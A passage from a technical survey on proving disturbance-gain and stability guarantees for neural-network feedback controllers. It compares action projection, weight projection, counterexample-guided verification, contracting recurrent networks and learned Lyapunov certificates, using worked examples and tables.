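Since R + B'TB is positive definite, the set is again an ellipsoid in u. Its centre is -(R + B'TB)⁻¹B'TAx, which is still linear in the state. Its axes now depend on R + B'TB instead of R alone, but this matrix is also constant, so the projection works as before. Summing the condition over all steps gives the energy bound, with sums in place of integrals.

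For the scalar plant with a hold of h seconds, A = e^h and B = e^h - 1. The weights become Q = R = h, the decay is a = 0.1h, and G = (e^h - 1)/√h if |w|² is the disturbance energy over the step. With P = 4, the allowed actions at x = 1 are as follows.

| Hold h | Allowed actions at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| Continuous control | -5.61 to -2.39 |
| 0.01 s | -5.50 to -2.38 |
| 0.05 s | -5.08 to -2.37 |
| 0.1 s | -4.62 to -2.36 |
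| 0.2 s | -3.90 to -2.33 |
| 0.4 s | -2.92 to -2.30 |
| 0.56 s or more | none |

Sampling mainly rules out strong actions. The lower limit on action strength hardly changes, because an action held between samples becomes stronger relative to the state as the state falls. If the sampling period exceeds about 0.56 seconds, gamma² I - G'PG is negative, and a disturbance can raise V by more than its allowance within a single step.

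P must come from a matching LMI. With S = P⁻¹ and Y = KS, the matrix

```
(1-a)S     (AS+BY)'       SQ^(1/2)   Y'R^(1/2)
AS+BY      S - GG'/gamma² 0          0
Q^(1/2)S   0              I          0
R^(1/2)Y   0              0          I
```

must be positive semidefinite, with S - GG'/gamma² positive definite. Caverly and Forbes list several equivalent forms of this test for a fixed linear system, without the decay term.

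### What happens between the samples

The discrete-time condition counts the output only at the samples, so it can miss problems between them. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (Schutz, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a mass whose position and velocity must stay within ±10. The paper computes the set of states from which a controller can respect these limits at every sample. The set for a sampling time of 1.5 seconds contains the set for 0.5 seconds, which makes slower control look safer, but the slower controller broke the limits between samples.

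For a linear plant, an exact method called lifting avoids this problem. *Signal Reconstruction via H-infinity Sampled-Data Control Theory* (2013) describes how lifting treats the whole signal over each sampling period as a single value of a discrete-time signal, so no information between samples is lost. For the scalar plant with h = 0.1, lifting lets the disturbance vary freely during the hold and counts the output energy continuously. The allowed actions at x = 1 then run from -4.70 to -2.35, close to the simpler result of -4.62 to -2.36. The difference would matter more in a plant that can vibrate within one sampling period.

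Another approach keeps the continuous-time condition and adds a safety margin. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) derives its condition from a second-order Taylor expansion over the hold. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) recomputes a margin at each sample. Both aim to keep the state within a safe region rather than limit a gain. Unlike the discrete-time ellipsoid, an H-infinity version of this approach would also need a bound on the disturbance, because an unbounded disturbance can move the state arbitrarily far during one hold.

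Some controllers save energy by sampling less often when the task is easy. Schutz and colleagues show how to do this while keeping the state within its limits. If the calculation checks every short step during a long hold, the safe set can only shrink as the hold gets longer. A controller can therefore switch to shorter holds at any time, but it must bring the state into the smaller set before switching to longer ones.

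### Limited actuators

Suppose the actuator in the scalar plant can only apply actions between -1 and 1. The smallest allowed action has size 2.39|x|, so the actuator cannot apply any allowed action once |x| exceeds 0.42.

Part of this restriction is unavoidable. When |x| is 1 or more, even full control effort cannot bring the undisturbed plant back to rest. The disturbance w = 2e^(-t), which has a total energy of 2, pushes the state from rest towards 1 against full effort. A disturbance with slightly more energy can push the state past 1 whatever the controller does, so no controller for this plant can meet a gain limit for all finite-energy disturbances.

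The simplest remedy is to restrict the guarantee to a smaller region x'Px ≤ c in which every state has an allowed action within the actuator's range. For P = 4, the region is |x| ≤ 0.42. By the peak bound on V, a plant that starts from rest stays inside it if the disturbance energy is at most 0.18. P = 10 gives a smaller region, |x| ≤ 0.37, but allows disturbance energy up to 0.34 because its storage function more tightly bounds how far a disturbance can push the state. Both figures are far below 2, so the certificate excludes much of what the actuator could handle.

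Local guarantees are common when inputs are limited. The stability theorem of Olkin and colleagues allows a limited set of actions, but it holds only near the target. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) likewise restricts the starting state to an ellipsoid and uses a closed-form formula to project the learned part of the action onto a bounded set.

Inside the region, the controller has to project onto the intersection of the ellipsoid and the actuator limits, because clipping the action afterwards can move it outside the ellipsoid. In the plant with two actuators, the action (-4, -2.2) lies in the ellipse at x = 1. If the first actuator can only reach -2, clipping gives (-2, -2.2), which lies outside the ellipse, although (-2, -1) would satisfy both constraints. A general solver such as the one by Grontas and colleagues can find the nearest point of the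 intersection.

A second remedy puts the limits into the LMI. If the ith actuator can reach at most size m, the linear policy respects this limit throughout x'Px ≤ c when

```
m²/c   Y_i
Y_i'   S
```

is positive semidefinite, where Y_i is the ith row of Y. The solver then looks for a P that suits the actuators. For the scalar plant, an engineer who wants to cover a disturbance energy of 0.3 from rest would set c = 1.2. This rules out P = 4 but permits P = 10. No P covers more than about 0.34, and relaxing gamma to 3 raises this only to 0.41. The engineer has to choose c in advance, and the test considers only linear policies. In a plant with several actuators, a policy that runs one at its limit and shifts the remaining work to the others might cover a larger region.

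### Fallback rules

When no allowed action exists, the controller follows a fallback rule. In the scalar plant, full effort towards zero violates the condition least. At x = 0.5, for instance, this action makes the left side of the condition 0.35 under the worst disturbance. Without disturbances, this rule still returns the plant to rest from any |x| below 1, but the gain limit no longer holds.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, measured how often such a rule is needed. They trained simulated quadrotors to follow a path, penalising actions that did not lower a quadratic function V fast enough. On a two-dimensional task, no action could lower V fast enough in 12 per cent of visited states when the range of actions was twice its normal size, and this share rose to 80 per cent as they shrank the range to 0.35 times normal.

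They replaced the target at those states with the best value any available action could achieve, plus a small slack. Some action can always meet this relaxed target, but V can still rise when the target is met. In the smallest range, a policy trained with the fixed target scored 72 out of a possible 250, 75 points behind the best method. The relaxed target kept the policy within 7 points of the best method in every test. Kushwaha and Biron stress that none of this guarantees stability.

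A more common fix for an empty action set is to add a penalised slack variable to the constraint, but this can also weaken the guarantee when an allowed action exists. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) restates the result that, for a standard controller with a safety constraint and a softened Lyapunov condition, no penalty weight guarantees even local asymptotic stability. The controller should therefore relax the projection's constraint only when the set is empty.

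A backup policy is more useful if it has its own proof of robustness. Donti and colleagues' robust predictive controller, one of their baselines, reverts to the robust linear policy whenever its matrix inequalities have no solution. This is safe because the linear policy meets the specification, but its output may exceed the actuators' limits. Yun and colleagues include the input limits from the start, deriving their constraints from a backup controller and projecting only onto actions that the hardware can apply.

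### Errors in the measured state

The projection builds the ellipsoid from the measured state, so a wrong reading puts it in the wrong place. If the state of the scalar plant is 1 but the sensor reads 0.8, the controller accepts actions from -4.49 to -1.91. The true range is -5.61 to -2.39, so the controller accepts actions between -2.39 and -1.91 that violate the condition. If the sensor always reads 20 per cent low, the weakest policy acts like u = -1.91x, and the closed-loop gain is 2.37 instead of 1.87. The plant becomes unstable under this policy if the sensor reads less than 42 per cent of the true value.

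If the measurement error has a known bound, the controller can be restricted to actions that are allowed at every state consistent with the reading. With an error of at most 20 per cent of the true state, a reading of 0.8 means x lies between 0.67 and 1, and the safe actions run from -3.74 to -2.39. This works for errors up to about 40 per cent, beyond which no action is allowed at both ends of the range.

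An absolute error bound is harder to handle. If the reading may be off by 0.05 in either direction, no action is safe for every state consistent with the reading once its magnitude falls below 0.124. Near rest, the reading does not determine which way to push. The controller is then guaranteed only to keep the state near zero, not to bring it to rest.

The error can also count as a disturbance. Let the reading be x + n, where n is the error. For the scalar plant, the reading obeys the original plant equation with w replaced by

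w - n + dn/dt

The projected policy therefore bounds the gain from this combined disturbance to the reading and the action. A constant offset of 0.05 counts as a disturbance of 0.05, but an error of amplitude 0.01 oscillating at 100 radians per second counts as about 1 because it changes so quickly. With several states, this bound also requires the combined error to enter the plant through G.

None of these bounds covers an attacker who can make a sensor output any value. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) addresses this case for safety constraints. Its guarantee starts only after several sampling periods, and holds only if the plant is still in the safe region then.

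### When the controller cannot measure the whole state

Many plants have states that no sensor measures. Consider a mass on a frictionless track with a sensor for its position but not its velocity. If the force depends only on the current position, it acts like a spring, however complicated the function. The sum of kinetic and spring energy never changes, so a moving mass never comes to rest. To slow the mass down, the controller needs its direction of motion, which it can determine only by comparing positions over time, so it must have memory.

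Soleymani and Jaillet study linear controllers of this kind, which have as many internal states as the plant. The storage function then covers both the plant and the controller, so P has twice as many rows and columns. A projection based on this P would still need the unmeasured states to compute the ellipsoid, so giving memory to the neural network that precedes it does not solve the problem.

One solution is to apply the projection to an estimate of the state. An observer runs a copy of the plant model and corrects it in proportion to the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. If the model is exact and linear, the estimation error does not depend on the actions, so the policy does not affect the gain from the disturbance to the error. The correction acts on the estimate like a disturbance, and the projected policy limits its effect.

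If the observer in the scalar plant multiplies the difference between the measurement and the estimate by 3, the correction is at most 1.5 times the size of the disturbance, and the estimation error is at most 0.5 times that size. Starting from rest with a correct estimate, the total gain is at most 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.5. Sensor noise counts as a disturbance of at most three times its size, so the fast oscillation of 0.01 now counts as 0.03 instead of 1. Raising the multiplier to 11 lowers the limit on the total gain to 2.3, but noise then counts as a disturbance of up to 11 times its size.

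The argument fails if the model is wrong, because the actions then affect the estimation error. Doyle's 1978 result on estimated states concerns the same weakness. An engineer would have to account for the model error in both the observer's design and the allowed set.

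## Other ways to certify a neural controller against disturbances

The projection method needs the state, or an estimate of it, and a short calculation before every action. Other methods build the guarantee into the controller before it runs, so its output can go straight to the plant. Some prove a limit on the disturbance gain, while others prove only stability or estimate the gain without proving a limit.

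### Projecting the weights instead of the actions

In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) project the network's weights during training. Their controller is a recurrent network, whose memory lets it work from partial measurements. They treat it as a linear system connected to activation functions, which are simple nonlinear functions, such as tanh, between the network's layers. They likewise treat the plant as a linear model connected to a block that contains its nonlinear and uncertain parts.

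This structure lets a matrix inequality cover the whole network. For an input v, the output of tanh lies between 0 and v, so tanh(v)(v - tanh(v)) is never negative. Junnarkar and colleagues add a positive multiple of this product for every activation function to the left side of the dissipation condition. The new condition is stricter, but it is quadratic in the states, activations and disturbance, so a solver can check it for all their values at once. Similar bounds describe the plant's uncertain block, and the storage function depends on the states of both plant and controller.

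Each round of training begins with an ordinary reinforcement-learning step, which may break the guarantee. A solver then looks for a matrix P and multipliers that certify the new weights. If none exist, a change of variables, much like the one that produced S and Y, makes the condition linear in unknowns that combine the weights, P and the multipliers. The solver finds the nearest point that satisfies the condition and takes P and the multipliers from it. It then holds these fixed and finds the certified weights closest to those from the training step. P can therefore change along with the network.

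*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* projected weights in this way earlier, but only to guarantee stability. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) extended this to a wider class of networks and trained the transformed unknowns directly. Junnarkar and colleagues found that projecting the original weights gave more consistent results and fewer sudden drops in reward.

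In one of their simulations, a cart carries a flexible metal rod, and the controller measures only the position of the rod's tip. They trained the controller on the flexible model but certified it on a rigid one, with an uncertain block large enough to cover the difference between the two models. The certificate limits the gain from a disturbance force to the cart's position and speed to 0.99. The certified network earned much more reward than a linear controller with the same certificate, and nearly as much as an uncertified network of the same kind.

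In an experiment with an inverted pendulum, the only requirement was stability, and the reward favored only low control effort. The certified network's control-effort penalty was about a tenth of the linear controller's. The unconstrained networks learned to output zero and let the pendulum fall, which is the best policy under that reward.

The method is conservative because it bounds each activation function separately. In the scalar plant, the policy u = -2.5x - 3tanh(x) passes with P = 4, since its gain always lies between 2.5 and 5.5. The policy u = -4x - 2tanh(x) + 2tanh(x), with the two tanh terms in separate parts of the network, is equal to u = -4x because the terms cancel. But the bounds allow one term to be zero while the other is at its limit, so the proof also has to cover u = -2x, which violates the gamma = 2 bound, and the check fails for every P. This example is artificial,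 but large networks contain many partial cancellations.

Network size is also an obstacle, because the computation needed for the projection grows with the sixth power of the number of plant states plus activation functions. The tests used two states and 16 activation functions. With 160 activation functions, the projection would take about half a million times as much computation. Even 32 made training unstable on the pendulum. Penalizing violations instead of projecting avoids the solver and worked on the pendulum. On the rod, a penalty strong enough to produce a certifiable controller earned about a quarter of the reward that projection did.

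*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) uses the same training loop to certify a disk margin, which measures how far the plant's response to actions may differ from the model before the loop can become unstable. Aviation regulators already state requirements in terms of stability margins. The margin in the paper's test covers any constant change in actuator strength between a 30 per cent loss and a 43 per cent increase, or a phase shift of 20 degrees, and some combinations of the two. The certified network earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000, compared with 1,500 for a linear controller with the same margin and 3,000 for unconstrained networks. The certificate proves robust stability but does not limit the gain from outside disturbances.

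### Training on counterexamples, then verifying

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak avoid most of these bounds in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. They train the controller and the storage function V together, then use a program called α,β-CROWN to try to prove the result correct. For a box of states and disturbances, the program computes a guaranteed lower bound on how far a condition is from failing. If the bound is too loose, it splits the box and repeats the computation. It works on the plant's actual equations, so only the parts of the plant that can't be written down need a separate bound.

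The proof requires that from any state with V(x) ≤ rho, the next state also has V ≤ rho for any disturbance within its limit. It also requires that V satisfy the dissipation condition for the chosen gain within that region.

An LMI provides the initial controller and a quadratic V. A small network multiplies the quadratic by a factor that can vary with the state, between 0.5 and 1.5 in the first example below. In every round, the algorithm draws random states and disturbances and also uses gradient descent to search for the points that violate the conditions most. It keeps the worst counterexamples and adjusts both networks to remove the violations. Another loss term favors a larger region. When the search finds no violations for several rounds, the algorithm simulates trajectories from farther out and enlarges the region to include those that return to rest. After training, α,β-CROWN searches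 for the largest rho it can verify.

Both examples use an inverted pendulum with a torque limit of 0.75 newton metres. In the first, a torque of up to 0.075 newton metres disturbs the pendulum, and the certificate bounds the gain from this torque to the angle and speed. In the second, the actuator may be up to 25 per cent stronger or weaker than in the model, and the certificate covers only stability. The table gives the area of the certified region in the angle-speed plane and the total computing time.

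| Certificate | Gain limit: area | Time (minutes) | Uncertain actuator: area | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Only V trained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The largest region in the first example is 78 times the size of the LMI's. Most of this improvement comes from the verifier. With the same controller and the same V, replacing the LMI with α,β-CROWN enlarges the region 51-fold, and training then enlarges that region by about 52 per cent. The LMI certifies a smaller region because it has to bound the sine in the pendulum's equation and the torque limit in the same crude way as activation functions.

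The gain limit of 100 in the first example is very loose. Under the strongest permitted disturbance, it allows a root-mean-square state of 7.5, in radians and radians per second. A disc with the same area as the largest certified region has a radius of only 2. Proving that the state stays in that region therefore probably limits the pendulum's motion more tightly than the gain limit does.

The guarantee can only be local for this plant. If the pendulum is at rest 70 degrees from upright, gravity and the worst disturbance together exceed the torque limit, so no controller could bring it back while that disturbance lasts. The verifier also needs bounded boxes of states and disturbances. It can prove only strict inequalities, and both sides of the dissipation condition approach zero close to rest, so Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak leave out a ball of radius about 0.03 around zero in the joint space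 of states and disturbances. A separate linear analysis might cover that ball. Their proof is for a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, so it doesn't cover what happens between steps.

### Networks that are stable for every weight

A third approach removes the need for projection or verification by using formulas that turn any list of numbers into the weights of a network with the required property. In the simplest case, a single gain of g tanh(theta) never exceeds g in size, whatever theta is. Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) extend this to recurrent networks. A REN is contracting for every choice of parameters, meaning that two copies given the same inputs converge to the same state, and designers can also limit its gain. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the parameters without constraints.

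The small-gain theorem guarantees that a feedback loop is stable when the gains of its two systems multiply to less than 1. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) applies it to networks that have a prescribed L2 gain by construction, so the loop is stable during and after training. The networks are defined directly in discrete time. Some earlier designs start in continuous time, and converting them for a digital controller can change the gain and lose the guarantee.

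The theorem needs a plant with a finite gain, so an unstable plant first needs a stabilising base controller. In the scalar plant, suppose u = -4x + v, where a network computes v from x. The gain from v to x is 1/3, so any network with a gain below 3 keeps the loop stable. A stable loop can still amplify disturbances strongly. For example, v = 2.9x gives u = -1.1x, whose disturbance gain is about 15. To guarantee gamma = 2, the same kind of calculation limits the network's gain to 1.15. With a memoryless network, the total feedback gain can then range from 2.85 to 5.15, whereas projection with P = 4 allows 2.39 to 5.61. A network with memory has more freedom than this range suggests, because the limit applies to its output energy over time and not to each action.

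The Youla parameterisation, which dates from the 1970s, removes much of the conservatism. It adds an observer like the one in the previous section and gives the network only the differences between measured and predicted values, which *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls surprises. The controller adds the network's output to the base controller's action. With an exact linear model, the actions do not affect the surprises, so the network cannot create a feedback loop through them. Any stable network therefore leaves the plant stable, however large its gain. For linear plants, the structure can represent every stabilising linear controller by using a stable linear system in place of the network.

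Limiting the disturbance gain still requires limiting the network's gain. Suppose the scalar plant's observer multiplies each surprise by 3, and the base policy is again u = -4x. The gain from the disturbance to the surprise is then 0.5. The base policy alone has a gain of 1.37, and the gain from the network's output to the performance output is 1. If the network's gain is g, the total gain is at most 1.37 + 0.5g. Every network with g up to 1.25 therefore meets gamma = 2.

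Nonlinear versions of the parameterisation have existed for decades. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) finds no extensive use of them in real systems, and notes that several require inverting a nonlinear operator, which complicates optimisation. RENs made a practical version possible. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) combined RENs with a nonlinear Youla structure for uncertain plants, and *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) did the same for linear plants with partial measurements.

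Barbara and colleagues treat plants that are nonlinear, partly measured and disturbed at the same time. If the plant is either fully measured or linear, a contracting network with a bounded gain makes the closed loop contracting with a bounded gain too. If the plant is nonlinear and only partly measured, unknown disturbances can prevent contraction. The closed loop then has a weaker property, in which its response to known inputs still contracts and its response to unknown disturbances stays bounded.

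Finding the base controller may be the hardest part in the nonlinear case. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* calls this an open challenge for general nonlinear plants and solves it for plants whose model is a recurrent network. The design also caps the action the trained network may add. A higher cap generally improves performance but can shrink the region of safe starting states until it is too small to be useful. Stability and the limits on actions and outputs hold even if training stops early.

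### Learned certificates that do not bound the gain

Some recent methods handle disturbances or use H-infinity terms but prove something other than a gain limit. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function V for disturbances whose size stays below a known function of the state. A verifier proves that V decreases at every state outside a small ball around rest. The state therefore ends up near rest and stays there, a property called ultimate boundedness. For an inverted pendulum, the certified region covers 72 to 75 per cent of the states considered, compared with 23 per cent for LQR.

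This doesn't limit the L2 gain. The proof allows V to rise inside the ball, whose radius is 0.3 for the pendulum. A brief push could start a small oscillation that never dies out, and its energy would grow without limit even though the push had finite energy.

Verification also takes much longer as the number of states grows. With the smallest networks, proving that V falls took Wei and colleagues less than two seconds on a graphics processor for two states, 13 seconds for four, about eight minutes for six and nine and a half hours for eight. Their verifier uses bounds on the networks' second and third derivatives, which lets it discard large boxes early. An older solver did not finish the four-state problem within four hours.

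Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, learn a storage function and a supply rate, using counterexamples from a solver until both satisfy the dissipation condition. Their plant model has no disturbance, and the supply rate depends on the state and the action. The proof therefore establishes stability, and optimality for a cost that training brings close to the user's intended cost, but it does not bound the disturbance gain.

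In *End-to-end QP-based policies*, Vega, Balaji and colleagues (2026) come closer to the H-infinity objective but give no proof. Their policy solves a small quadratic program at every step, and training adjusts the program's coefficients. To imitate H-infinity design, they apply sinusoidal disturbances at a set of frequencies to a sample of plants and minimise the largest gain they measure. On a simple linear plant, the trained policy came close to the classical H-infinity controller.

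The largest gain found by sampling frequencies can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. In the scalar plant, the policy u = -2x has a gain of 2.24 at frequency zero but exactly 2 at 0.5 radians per second. If the lowest sampled frequency is 0.5, the policy appears to meet the limit. A finer grid reduces this error for linear plants, but a nonlinear plant's response to sinusoids doesn't determine its gain.

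### What action projection offers in comparison

Action projection works with any network, whatever its size and whether or not it has biases, which Junnarkar and colleagues leave out to avoid shifting the plant's rest point. The LMI for P depends only on the plant, so for the plant that Donti and colleagues used, the matrix is 13 × 13 whether the network has 16 activation functions or a million. The network needs no verification, even after retraining, whereas a controller from the counterexample method needs a new proof each time it is retrained. Such a proof took 26 minutes for a pendulum controller with only eight activation functions.

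The drawbacks of projection are that it needs the state, must run at every step and requires all actions to fit one storage function. An engineer could relax the last restriction by using a learned storage function V, as in the other methods. If the action and the disturbance enter the plant equation linearly, a learned V also gives an ellipsoid of allowed actions at each state. The verifier would then only have to show that the ellipsoid is never empty in the chosen region. That condition depends on the plant and V but not on the policy network, so the policy could still be of any size and change at any time.

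| Method | Disturbance gain | Run-time cost | Nonlinear plants | Partial observation | Guarantee during training | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action projection | Proved | Network and one projection per action | With a suitable V or a bound on model error | Needs an observer | Yes, for any weights | Every action must fit one V |
| Weight projection | Proved | Network only | With bounds on the nonlinear parts | Yes | Yes, after each projection | Separate bounds on each activation function |
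| Counterexamples and verification | Proved within a region | Network only | Yes | Possible, but both tests measured the full state | No | Limited by the region and the verifier's bounds |
| Stable for every weight | Proved if the network's gain is small enough | Network, base controller and often an observer | With a suitable base controller | Yes, with a weaker guarantee for nonlinear plants | Yes | Low for linear plants, otherwise depends on the base controller |
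| Learned robust Lyapunov function | Not proved; the state ends up near rest | Network only | Yes, for few states | No | No | Limited by the region and the worst-case disturbance |
| Learned quadratic program | Estimated from samples | One quadratic program per action | Yes, without proof | Yes, without proof | No | None, and the estimate may be too low |
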